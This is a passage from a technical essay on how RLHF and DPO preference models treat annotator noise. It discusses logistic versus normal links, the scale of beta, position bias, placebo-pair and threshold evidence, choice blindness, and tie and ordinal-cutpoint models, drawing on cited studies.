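| 4 | 4.41 | 5.66 | 1.09 | 2.03 |
| 6 | 6.59 | 10.56 | 1.10 | 2.88 |

For a wrong click, the logistic loss soon becomes almost linear in the gap, and its gradient never exceeds 1.10 per JND. The normal loss grows roughly with the square of the gap, so its gradient keeps increasing. It is almost twice the logistic gradient at 4 JNDs and more than two and a half times at 6 JNDs.

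When the reward model scores two answers 4 JNDs apart, one wrong label cancels 81 correct ones under the logistic link and 286 under the normal. If annotators click the wrong answer once in a hundred times for reasons unrelated to the answers (lapses), the normal link will therefore compress large gaps more. But its stronger pull is useful when the label is right and the reward model is wrong, because training then corrects a serious misranking sooner. Which link is better for large gaps depends on whether the annotator or the model is usually wrong when they disagree.

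### Scale and shape in DPO

The same difference appears in DPO, where the policy's own probabilities supply the gap. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) derives the linear and quadratic growth of the two losses as part of a study of β, DPO's main setting. The policy's margin, Δ, is how far training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, compared with the reference model. For a link F, the loss is −log F(βΔ).

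Kruzhilov shows that β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the reference model divided by the scale of the annotators' noise. Choices alone can determine this ratio but not its two parts. Developers usually read β as the strength of the penalty, so they expect a smaller β to allow more drift. With the logistic link and β at 0.1, one JND is a margin of about 11, which means the policy has to multiply the odds of the preferred answer by about 59,000 before DPO assigns the preference a probability of 75%.

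β has a second effect, because it also multiplies the gradient. At the start of training the gradient with respect to the margin is β/2, so halving β also halves the first steps. Kruzhilov tested the consequences on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, with HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. Plain gradient descent ran at one learning rate with 14 values of β. Drift, measured as Kullback-Leibler divergence per token, was 0.04 at the smallest β of 0.0005. It peaked at 1.00 when β was 0.0025 and fell to 0.01 when β was 0.3. On the usual reading, the smallest β should have produced the most drift, but its gradients were too weak to move the model far. AdamW, an optimizer that rescales its own steps, largely hides this effect at ordinary values of β.

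Runs with nearly the same loss can also produce very different policies. Two groups of runs on another dataset, UltraFeedback, used β values of 0.01 and 0.02, with learning rates set so that β times the learning rate was the same in both. Their final validation losses were 0.5210 and 0.5219. Yet the policies with the smaller β had drifted about three times as far, and they won 49% of length-adjusted comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, compared with 62% for the others. The loss depends only on β times the margin, so halving β while doubling the margin leaves it unchanged.

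Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant, so that β no longer changes the size of the first steps. The best-fitting policy stays the same. With matched learning rates, the new loss and ordinary DPO showed no statistically significant difference on two benchmarks across eight paired runs, as expected from the algebra. Kruzhilov does not claim that the new loss produces better models.

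β also multiplies the gradient under the normal link. At equal β and a margin of zero, the normal loss is 1.60 times as steep as the logistic loss. Nearly all of that difference comes from the units, since the pulls at zero in the table above are 0.54 and 0.55. Switching links without changing β would therefore change the assumed noise and the size of the first steps as well as the shape of the curve. Setting β for the normal link to 0.61 times its logistic value would isolate the effect of the curve's shape. Kruzhilov derives the normal loss but trains only with logistic losses, so these experiments do not show how the normal link's steeper tail would affect a policy.

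### The case for keeping the logistic link

The strongest argument for the normal link is practical. It combines easily with Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that estimate an unknown function together with the uncertainty at each point. The uncertainty matters when a system has only a few comparisons and must decide which one to ask for next. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which describes a method for matching users to language models through comparisons, uses the normal link for this compatibility and because it follows from normally distributed impressions. Standard reward models return a single score and don't use this advantage.

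The logistic link is more convenient because its inverse and the gradient of its loss both have simple formulas, which the normal curve lacks. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, also credit the logistic curve with a better empirical fit, citing work on chess ratings, but results from competitive games are weak evidence about annotators. A better reason to use the logistic link is that it penalizes unlikely labels less severely, since people who label thousands of pairs will sometimes click the wrong answer. The logistic curve also has a psychological derivation besides Luce's, from models in which a judge accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold.

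Developers can also make the choice of link matter less by choosing which pairs of answers to compare. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) uses a bound on the error of a fitted reward to recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward. Under the logistic link, misjudging a win rate by one percentage point shifts the estimated gap by about 0.04 JNDs when the rate is near 50%, but by about 0.9 JNDs when it is near 99%. Close pairs avoid this instability, and the logistic and normal links agree on them. But both links then rely on the assumption that even the smallest difference in quality makes people slightly more likely to choose the better answer.

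## How do people judge when two answers are almost equally good?

The smooth-noise account is one of three accounts of how people choose when two answers are almost equally good. It assumes that even the smallest difference in quality affects choices, and its curve of choice probability against the quality gap is steepest at a gap of zero.

On the threshold account, a person cannot register a difference smaller than a certain size, called the threshold. Below it the annotator guesses, so the curve stays flat at 50% until the gap passes the threshold, then rises. A threshold limits what a person can perceive, unlike a criterion, which new instructions can move.

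Annotators may also choose for reasons other than quality, such as which answer they read first or which one suits their mood. Such choices can be quick, confident and even repeatable, but they are weak evidence of which answer is better.

### How position bias flattens the curve

Suppose an annotator favors whichever answer comes first, as if it had b extra units of reward. The better answer then has an advantage of gap + b when it comes first and gap − b when it comes second. If the developer shuffles the order, each case happens half the time, and the pooled curve for a link F is

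P(better answer chosen) = ½F(gap − b) + ½F(gap + b)

At a gap of zero the two terms average to 50%, because the link is symmetric. Shuffling removes the bias from the average, but the averaged curve is still less steep at zero than the original link. Its slope there equals the original link's slope at a distance b from its center, where the link is flatter. The table uses the logistic link, and its last row shows, for comparison, an unbiased annotator who guesses up to a gap of 1, where the logistic curve starts to rise.

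| Annotator | First of two equal answers chosen | Slope at zero (points per unit of gap) | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 50% | 25.0 | 62% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| b = 1 | 73% | 19.7 | 60% | 69% | 84% | 97% |
| b = 2 | 88% | 10.5 | 55% | 61% | 74% | 94% |
| b = 4 | 98% | 1.8 | 51% | 52% | 56% | 75% |
| Threshold of 1 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 73% | 95% |

When the bias toward the first answer, b, exceeds 1.3, the annotator picks the first of two equal answers more than 79% of the time, and the curve pooled over both orders is no longer steepest where the answers are equally good. When b is 4, the pooled curve is nearly flat at that point, even though the annotator follows a logistic curve exactly in each order.

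A position bias of 2 and a threshold of 1 produce almost the same choice rates when the gap between answers is 2 or 4. Separating the comparisons by which answer was shown first would distinguish them. Position bias produces two ordinary logistic curves shifted in opposite directions, whereas a threshold produces a curve with a flat stretch in both orders.

A reward model can learn a preference for long answers because length is a property of the answer, and choices then follow the learned reward closely. But no score for the answer itself can account for position bias, which depends on where the answer is shown.

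The same averaging applies to an annotator's state of mind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, let the reward of each answer depend on the annotator's state, such as mood or attention, and average the logistic link over the states in the data. Position bias is the special case of two equally common states. Their paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data yet.

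Most influences of this kind would make the curve shallower without creating a flat stretch. If they scatter around zero in a single bell-shaped spread, they act like extra noise, and the pooled curve is still steepest at zero. A strong position bias can flatten the center because it pushes choices by the same large amount in opposite directions, depending on the order of the answers.

To tell the three accounts apart, a researcher would need many choices at several small, known gaps in quality, with the presentation order recorded. Nobody knows the true gap between two chatbot answers, so the evidence about annotators is indirect. A choice rate near 50% doesn't favor any account, because all three predict an even split when the gap is zero.

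### Preferences between identical products

Sensory scientists, who study how people judge food and drink, can make two options exactly equal by serving the same product twice, which they call a placebo pair. Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, gave 96 Americans and 192 Japanese people six pairs of grapefruit juices, including three identical pairs. Participants could answer "no preference", but the Americans did so for only 24% of the identical pairs and the Japanese for 9%, and otherwise they reported preferring one of the two juices.

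People often state a preference between identical products. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, found that a majority of consumers did so with potato chips, orange juices or cookies. Asking people how much they liked each product, instead of which they preferred, produced slightly fewer of these false preferences. Lam, King and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, reported that fewer than 30% of consumers chose "no preference" in any of their tests of beverages and chips. Even people who chose consistently within one kind of test were inconsistent across kinds.

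*Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) explains that the share of people who state a preference between two identical samples (a placebo pair) depends on the product. Researchers call the expected share for a type of product its identicality norm, and they compare the results for a new pair with that norm. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) explains that placebo pairs can also identify people who avoid the "no preference" option, so that researchers can drop them from the analysis. *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test* (Bi, Lee and O'Mahony, 2015) keeps everyone and uses the placebo pairs to estimate the response bias.

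In Thurstone's model, two sips of the same juice can make different impressions, so a person who reports one of these "false" preferences may honestly prefer one sip. But people may also have noticed no difference and picked a juice because the question implied that one was better. Kim and colleagues attribute the choices on placebo pairs to hidden demands of the test like this one. The contrast between Americans and Japanese also suggests that reporting habits matter, since the two groups more likely differed in their willingness to say "no preference" than differed greatly in how the juice tasted to them.

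Hasegawa and colleagues found no clear tendency, on average, to choose the first juice, but some people could still have favored the first sample and others the second. These biases would cancel out at a gap of zero but still flatten the pooled curve.

Position can matter a great deal when nothing else distinguishes the options. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody gave position as a reason. If position produced odds of 4 to 1 in a choice between two answers, b would be about 1.4 and the slope at zero would fall from 25 points to 16. The curve would still rise through zero, so position bias must be extreme to look like a threshold.

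The same placebo test wouldn't work on annotators, because they would see that the two texts were identical. A researcher could use two differently worded answers, but couldn't guarantee that they were equally good. If annotators behave like the juice drinkers, a forced choice will record a winner for every pair of equally good answers, and the label will look the same as one from a real preference. A "no difference" button would catch only some of these cases, which complicates models that use those responses.

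### Evidence against a true threshold

*Preference can be more powerful than detection of oddity* (1992) provides the most direct test of the threshold account. People tasted three samples of water, two distilled and one from the tap. They picked the tap water more consistently when asked which sample they preferred than when asked which was the odd one out.

A strict threshold model instead predicts that preferences will never be more consistent than detection. People who don't notice a difference should have random preferences, and those who do notice it may still disagree about which water is nicer.

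*Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity* (Geelhoed, Ennis and MacRae) traced the result to the different decisions that the two tasks require. For example, the two distilled samples might register at 0 and 2 on a scale of taste strength, and the tap water at 2.5. A person who likes a stronger taste picks the tap water. A person looking for the odd one out wrongly picks the sample at 0, because 2 and 2.5 are close together. At a d′ of 1, picking the strongest of three samples succeeds about 63% of the time, and picking the odd one only 42%.

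In a new experiment, Geelhoed and colleagues gave some preference tasks the same decision structure as the oddity task, and the advantage of preference disappeared. A model with the same d′ for everyone fitted all the data closely, assuming that 25% of people preferred distilled water.

These studies support smooth noise over a strict threshold. People's preferences contained information about a difference that they often failed to identify, and a strict threshold would have blocked that information. But the researchers tested only one difference between two waters and did not measure how preferences change as the difference shrinks toward zero. The result also applies imperfectly to chatbot answers, because readers can nearly always see that two answers differ. A threshold for answers would have to be the smallest difference in quality that annotators bother to weigh, which is closer to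 a criterion than to a limit of perception.

### Telling two things apart and preferring one

Two options can be obviously different and equally good. Jepsen and Jensen (2026), in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, measured both perceived differences and preferences on the same recordings. They cleaned 45 short clips of noisy speech with four AI systems, then asked 92 volunteers to compare the results with each other and with clean recordings.

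In a triangle test, listeners heard three clips, two of them identical, and tried to pick the odd one out. They were right in 1,775 of 2,541 trials, or 70%, where guessing would give 33%. In a separate test, they heard two versions of a clip and either chose the one they would prefer for everyday listening or answered "no preference". They stated a preference in 68% of trials.

The two percentages are close, but they measure different things, and what they imply depends on the model. Under a threshold model, listeners who hear a difference are always right and the rest guess, so 70% correct means they heard the difference in about 55% of trials. They must then have stated preferences between some clips that sounded the same to them, as people do with placebo pairs. Under signal detection theory, if all the pairs were equally hard, 70% correct in a triangle test corresponds to a d′ of about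 2.5. At that sensitivity, a listener asked which of two clips had more of some quality, such as background noise, would be right 96% of the time. The 32% of "no preference" answers would then come mostly from people who could hear a difference and didn't mind it.

The results for individual systems show more clearly that telling two clips apart is different from preferring one. Listeners could tell clips processed by one system, MambAttention, from clean recordings, yet on average they liked the two equally. They had the most trouble telling MambAttention from another system, MeanFlow (56% correct), but tended to prefer MambAttention. Jepsen and Jensen caution that each pair of systems used different clips, so comparisons between pairs are rough. The standards body ASTM also separates preference from discrimination, and its procedure for paired preference tests does not address whether people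 perceive two samples as different.

A gap of zero therefore means that an annotator's reasons for and against each answer balance, even when the answers are very different, such as when one is warm and thorough and the other is brisk and exact. Jepsen and Jensen also found that, for some pairs of systems, listeners often had a preference but disagreed about which system was better. Such disagreement can also produce an even split.

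Their study also illustrates how a poor measure of the quality gap can make a curve look flat. They compared listeners' choices with automatic scores of speech quality. Differences in SCOREQ had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the direction of preference, while differences in PESQ, a much older and more popular score, had a correlation of only 0.31. The same choices will look less sensitive to quality when plotted against PESQ than against SCOREQ. A flat stretch in a plot of annotators' choices against reward-model scores could have the same cause.

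### When annotators judge the same answers again

Repeating a comparison shows how stable a choice is, even when the size of the difference in quality between the answers is unknown. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. In the main study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to personal information about the user and one without. Participants could rate either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two "about the same".

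Ten of the participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. When they had first called an answer slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%). When they had called it much better, they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%). The 95% intervals, 41–74% and 60–84%, are wide even before accounting for all the choices coming from only ten people. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

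People stated a definite preference the first time they judged each of the 75 pairs, and a choice counted as stable only if they preferred the same answer again. A repeat judgment of "about the same" therefore counted as a change, although the paper doesn't report how many there were. This lowers the rate of stable choices expected from guessing. If 18% of repeat judgments were "about the same", as in the full dataset, and people guessed on the rest, they would prefer the same answer again only 41% of the time.

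The 59% match rate is therefore compatible with both pure guessing and a useful lean toward one answer. If there were no ties and people chose independently each time, picking their usual favorite with probability p, their two choices would match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 59% gives a p of 71%, and 74% gives 85%. The order of the two match rates fits smooth noise, but the sample is too small to rule out a threshold. Position bias could also have raised both rates if the answers appeared on the same sides each time.

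*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* responds to the low consistency by fitting and testing its reward model on only the 291 clear preferences out of 673. Discarding the other labels loses nothing if people merely guess on close pairs, but if the logistic link holds, those labels were among the most informative in the dataset.

Reversing the order of the answers tests for position effects. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 graduate students compare answers to a sample of 50 questions, with each pair shown in both orders. The answers in the easy pairs came from six models of very different ability, while those in the hard pairs all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judgments in the two orders conflicted for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones.

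Different students judged the two orders, so these conflicts mix position bias with ordinary disagreement between people. Without ties, guessing would produce conflicts on half of all pairs. The hard pairs produced fewer conflicts than that, but two answers from the same model can still differ noticeably in quality. The 33.2% is an average over pairs with many different gaps in quality, and it could include some pairs on which everyone guessed.

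### Reading an answer and hearing it

If quality decides close choices, it should matter little whether people read or hear the answers. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) converted 100 pairs of answers from PRISM to synthetic speech. One group of people read the answers and another heard them. About nine people in each group rated each answer on a slider from 1 to 100. The two groups' average ratings favored the same answer in 53 of the 100 pairs, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. Agreement rose when the researchers left out pairs with small differences in ratings.

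The switch from text to speech may not have reversed all 47 preferences, because averages of nine ratings are noisy, especially for close pairs. Even if people truly preferred the same answer in both formats, and each group had a 70% chance of finding it, the groups would agree on only 58% of pairs.

Other results in the study suggest that the format did change some preferences. A statistical model fit the data better when it allowed the effect of audio to vary between prompts. On the 40 prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, the groups favored different answers 68% of the time, compared with 35% on the others. Random noise alone would produce at most about 50% disagreement, but with only 40 prompts, the excess needs confirmation.

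Broukhim and colleagues found some support for the idea that factors other than content decide close choices. Both groups rated the second answer they encountered slightly higher. They also rated longer answers higher, and length had a stronger effect on readers.

The researchers also collected ratings from language models, which come close to an independent measure of the gap between two answers. A single person favored the same answer as the whole group on only 49–52% of prompts where the models' ratings were closest together, and on 76–78% where they were furthest apart. People's choices evidently become more predictable as the gap grows, but two points are too few to tell whether the curve rises immediately or only after a flat stretch.

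### Choice blindness

People may also fail to notice when their choice is switched. In Wu's experiment, 50 annotators each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and then explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer labeled as the annotator's choice. Annotators pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none. Nine of those 39 described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward, so some people had probably noticed swaps without pointing them out.

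One annotator picked an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the annotator praised that answer for its specific and accurate information.

Psychologists call this choice blindness. It shows that annotators' explanations are an unreliable guide to why they chose an answer, but it doesn't show that they chose at random. The page displayed one answer on its own, and a person can choose sensibly between two unfamiliar texts but then forget which was which. The 91% isn't an error rate for training labels either, because the swaps came after annotators had chosen. The experiment also didn't measure how close the answers were, so it can't distinguish smooth noise from a threshold. Wu's finding that these annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time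 is more relevant to the labels, and suggests that many of the pairs were close.

Wu argues that close pairs are the most vulnerable to choice blindness. The evidence comes from a companion experiment with language-model judges, which more often accepted a false account of their choice when their original preference was "weak". But "weak" there meant that the judge had disagreed with the human label, which doesn't measure how close the judge found the two answers.

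In another experiment, Wu reversed labels in a public preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. With random reversals, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved at 16% reversed labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. The small model still ranked more than 61% of test pairs correctly with 30% of labels reversed. Random reversals pull every choice rate toward 50%, but the better answer is still chosen more often as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed, so the gaps shrink well before the order changes.

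When Wu reversed the labels on only the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the small model disagreed with the version trained on the original labels on 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps led to disagreement on only 23%. This is surprising, because under the logistic loss a wrong label produces a larger gradient when the gap is larger.

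If annotators had guessed on the pairs with small gaps between reward-model scores, reversing their labels would have done no harm, because random labels stay random when reversed. The harm it did implies that those labels contained information about what annotators preferred. The experiment doesn't rule out a threshold below which annotators can only guess, because a small gap can mean that the reward model has failed to learn a difference that people see easily. But it is evidence against discarding pairs as guesswork just because the gap is small.

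## How can a model represent "no difference"?

If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. R. Duncan Luce pointed out in a 1956 paper that indifference doesn't work this way. His example is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. If 401 cups run from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube, the person can't taste the difference between neighboring cups and is indifferent between them, but still clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

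Luce called this kind of ordering a semiorder. Each option has a value, and the person prefers one option to another only if its value is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and three answers have values of 0, 0.7 and 1.4. An annotator reports no difference between the first and second answers or between the second and third, but prefers the third to the first. We can infer from these reports that the gap between the first and third answers is more than 1, because the annotator prefers the third, and at most 2, because each tie means a gap of at most 1.

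A fixed threshold also implies that if A beats B and C beats D, then whichever of A and C has the higher value must beat both B and D. Researchers can test this, and annotators' choices would often violate it. People change their minds about the same pair, as the ten people in the retest study did, so a usable model needs noise as well as a threshold.

### Two ways to add a tie

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published such a model in 1967. The annotator's felt difference is the true gap plus a random error from a logistic distribution, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The annotator names a winner only if the felt difference is larger than a threshold, α, and otherwise reports a tie. If A is better than B by a gap g, then

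P(A wins) = σ(g − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−g − α)

and a tie takes up the remaining probability. With α at zero, ties disappear and the Bradley-Terry model returns. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain that Rao and Kupper had in mind judges whose senses are not sharp enough to detect small differences. The formulas are often easier to use with ν = exp(α). Two equally good answers then tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), which is one third when ν is 2.

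The same model turned up in robotics under another name. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied robots that learn what a person wants by showing two possible movements and asking which is better. They added an "About Equal" answer and, building on a 1977 paper by K. Krishnan, a "minimum perceivable difference", δ:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + r(B) − r(A)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

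The first line is σ(g − δ). Multiplying out the second line gives 1 minus the two win probabilities, so this is the Rao-Kupper model with δ in place of α. In their simulations δ was 1, which makes two equally good movements tie 46% of the time.

Adding an "About Equal" answer fixed a flaw in a popular method for choosing questions. That method favors questions whose answers the robot finds hardest to predict, so its ideal question shows two identical movements, which teaches the robot nothing. In a less extreme case, the robot asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second. With the added option, identical movements were no longer the ideal question, and simulated users gave fewer wrong answers. But the study doesn't show that people's ties follow the Rao-Kupper model, because the simulated users followed its tie formula by design and the human participants answered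 only forced choices.

Roger Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom instead, under which A's wins and B's wins stay in the ratio of the answers' strengths even when ties are possible. The Rao-Kupper model breaks this rule. In Davidson's 1970 model, the three outcomes have probabilities in these proportions, where λ = exp(r) is an answer's strength:

A wins : B wins : tie = λ(A) : λ(B) : t√(λ(A)λ(B))

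The number t sets how common ties are, and equally good answers tie with probability t/(2 + t). *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) lists the model's properties. The most important one here is that the odds among untied comparisons are exactly those of the Bradley-Terry model.

### What happens when developers drop or split ties

Developers who use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss can handle ties by dropping them or by counting each one as half a win for each answer. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models instead give ties their own probability. If the true odds are 3 to 1, a log-odds gap of 1.10, then under the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 2 the better answer wins 3/(3 + 2) = 60% of the time, the worse answer wins 1/(1 + 6) = 14%, and the other 26% are ties. Davidson's model gives the same share of ties when t = 0.80.

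| Model | Better answer wins | Tie | Worse answer wins | Gap after dropping ties | Gap after splitting ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 60.0% | 25.7% | 14.3% | 1.44 | 0.99 |
| Davidson | 55.7% | 25.7% | 18.6% | 1.10 | 0.78 |

Dropping ties doesn't distort the estimated gap between two answers under Davidson's model, but it inflates the gap under Rao and Kupper's. For example, if the better answer would win 75% of the time without a tie option, a Rao-Kupper threshold that turns a fifth of those wins into ties also turns more than two fifths of the worse answer's wins into ties, because most of the worse answer's wins were narrow. The remaining comparisons make the gap look 31% larger than it is.

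Dropping ties stretches small gaps by a larger factor than large ones, so it changes the ratios between gaps as well as the unit of reward. With ν at 2, very small gaps grow by a third, while very large ones grow by a fixed 0.69, so a gap of 6 becomes 6.69.

Splitting ties shrinks the gap under both models. Under Rao-Kupper, the resulting curve is ½σ(g − α) + ½σ(g + α), the same as for an annotator with position bias α.

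The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models of ties are hard to tell apart using Chatbot Arena votes. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli et al., 2024) fitted both to 1.37 million votes, of which 20.4% were ties. The average log-loss per vote was 1.0095 for Rao-Kupper and 1.0100 for Davidson, but Davidson fitted better when each chatbot had its own tie parameter. With a single tie parameter, both models were poor at predicting how often particular pairs of chatbots tied. These results therefore don't establish whether it is safe to drop ties.

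How a model handles ties hardly matters for a leaderboard, which needs only the order. Ameli and colleagues compared 30 ranking models, including ones that dropped or split the ties, and the rank correlations between their leaderboards ranged from 0.96 to 1. Firth and colleagues give one reason for this stability. If every item is compared with every other equally often, Davidson's model ranks them exactly as a league table would, with two points for a win and one for a tie.

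### Does a tie show a limit of perception?

Rao and Kupper described α as a "threshold of sensory perception". In signal detection theory, this threshold is a criterion that the annotator chooses, so the share of ties depends partly on how willing the annotator is to report small differences.

*TrustRoboReward*, a 2026 paper on reward models for robots, describes a prompt that asks an AI judge to compare two videos of a robot at work. To keep the labels informative, the prompt allows a tie only when both videos "genuinely show the same level of task completion". This instruction works only if ties depend at least partly on a criterion, so developers are already relying on that being true. The difference between the American and Japanese juice drinkers also suggests that it is.

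The two interpretations of α predict the same wins, ties and losses, but different choices if the tie button is removed. In the example above, 25.7% of judgments were ties. If α is a limit of perception, annotators must guess on those, and the better answer gets half of them. If α is a criterion, annotators still have a faint impression of which is better, and the better answer gets 58% of these judgments. Under Davidson's model, it gets 75% if Luce's axiom also applies to removing the button.

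| Account of ties | Tied judgments that go to the better answer in a forced choice | All forced choices that go to the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, α as a limit of perception | 50% | 73% |
| Rao-Kupper, α as a criterion | 58% | 75% |
| Davidson | 75% | 75% |

The overall rates in the last column are so close that telling the accounts apart would take a great many judgments. Returning to the tied pairs and asking annotators to pick a side would take fewer. About 280 such choices would usually be enough to distinguish 58% from 50%, if other judgments had already established which answer was better. The experiments with tap water suggest that these forced choices would contain some information, but nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on chatbot answers.

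If α is a criterion, the logistic link can hold exactly for forced choices even if annotators would often declare a tie when given the option. A high rate of ties is therefore not evidence that the psychometric function is flat at its center.

### How annotators disagree about ties

Two studies from late 2026 found that people disagree more often about whether there is a difference than about which answer is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had annotators compare 120 pairs of language model answers, with ties allowed. The five annotators in the final analysis called a tie 23% of the time. In 63% of the disagreements between two annotators, one called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had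 left out a sixth annotator who agreed less with the rest, so these figures somewhat overstate agreement.

In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two language researchers to rank four research proposals on each of ten topics, again with ties allowed, and converted the rankings into pairwise verdicts. The two researchers gave the same verdict in 44% of cases. In another 46%, one reported a tie and the other a preference. They favored opposite proposals in the remaining 10%.

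These patterns would appear even if annotators had identical criteria, so they don't show that annotators share an order of quality and differ only in their criteria. Two annotators who both follow the Rao-Kupper example, with the same gap, the same threshold and independent noise, would give the same verdict 45% of the time. One would call a tie and the other would state a preference 38% of the time, and they would state opposite preferences 17% of the time. Ties would therefore be involved in 69% of their disagreements. Even if annotators labeled pairs at random, with ties 23% of the time, ties would be involved in 54% of their disagreements.

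A lack of contradiction is also weak evidence of a shared order when ties are common, since someone who called every pair a tie would never contradict anyone. Casu and colleagues' kappa for the pairs on which both annotators picked a side is better evidence. To find out whether annotators have different criteria, a researcher would need to compare how often each person calls a tie on the same pairs, and ideally follow up with forced choices.

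Both studies show why a single agreement rate can mislead. If a developer counts a tie against a preference as a full disagreement, Ma and colleagues' two researchers agreed 44% of the time, which looks close to useless. Casu and colleagues give half credit for such cases, which would raise the same pair's score to 67% before any correction for chance.

### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Many annotation screens have more than three options. The Rao-Kupper model extends to them by adding more thresholds, or cutpoints, along the felt difference. Statisticians call the result ordered logit. Suppose an annotator says "about the same" when the felt difference is less than 0.69 in either direction, "slightly better" between 0.69 and 2.20, and "much better" above that. At a true gap of 1.10, the model gives these shares:

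| Report about the better answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Much better | 25.0% |
| Slightly better | 35.0% |
| About the same | 25.7% |
| Slightly worse | 10.7% |
| Much worse | 3.6% |

Combining the two "better" rows gives 60%, and combining the two "worse" rows gives 14%, the same as before.

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a "slightly better" label pushes the reward gap up without limit. In a cutpoint model, the same label is most probable when the gap is 1.44, midway between the label's two cutpoints, so training on it raises smaller gaps and reduces larger ones.

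*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes simpler adjustments that developers had used earlier. Llama 2's developers required a larger gap for stronger preferences, with margins such as 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The HelpSteer2 team multiplied the loss by up to three for strong preferences. Other developers replaced each label with a probability, such as 95% for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest. Under the logistic link, those probabilities correspond to assumed gaps of 2.94 and 0.62. The developers chose all of these numbers by hand.

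Afsharrad and colleagues learned the cutpoints along with the rewards. They trained three open language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, whose labels run from −3 to +3. They then used two benchmarks to test how well each reward model picked the better answer. Their main method, which uses the same cutpoints in both directions, had the best average in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. In those seven, its lead over the best older adjustment was a modest 0.2 to 4.1 percentage points. An older adjustment came first in four of the other five.

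The cutpoint model predicted how strong a preference annotators would report considerably better than the older reward models did. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The older models, with cutpoints added after training, reached at most 16% and 49%.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that their model's mistakes were much smaller than those of a plain Bradley-Terry model. On one benchmark, the average gap in favor of the wrong answer fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Some of that drop may come from a change of scale. The method penalizes large cutpoints to keep the rewards and cutpoints from growing together without limit, and this penalty also shrinks the rewards. The number of mistakes, which doesn't depend on scale, fell from 433 to 282.

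In another experiment relevant to the criterion, they shifted labels by one level, as if annotators had become stricter or more lenient. Even with every label shifted, the average benchmark score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean labels. Learned cutpoints can compensate for a change that all annotators share, but annotators who use "slightly better" in different ways would each need their own cutpoints.

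*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* models a rating for each answer instead of a grade for the comparison. Each answer gets a probability for every quality rating. The answer with the higher rating wins, and equal ratings count for neither side. If two answers each had an equal chance of every rating from 1 to 10, they would tie 10% of the time. However, the training data contain only winners and losers, so every label pushes the probability of a tie down, and the model can't learn how often people see no difference. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but its comparison doesn't isolate the effect of allowing equal ratings.

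### Training a policy on ties

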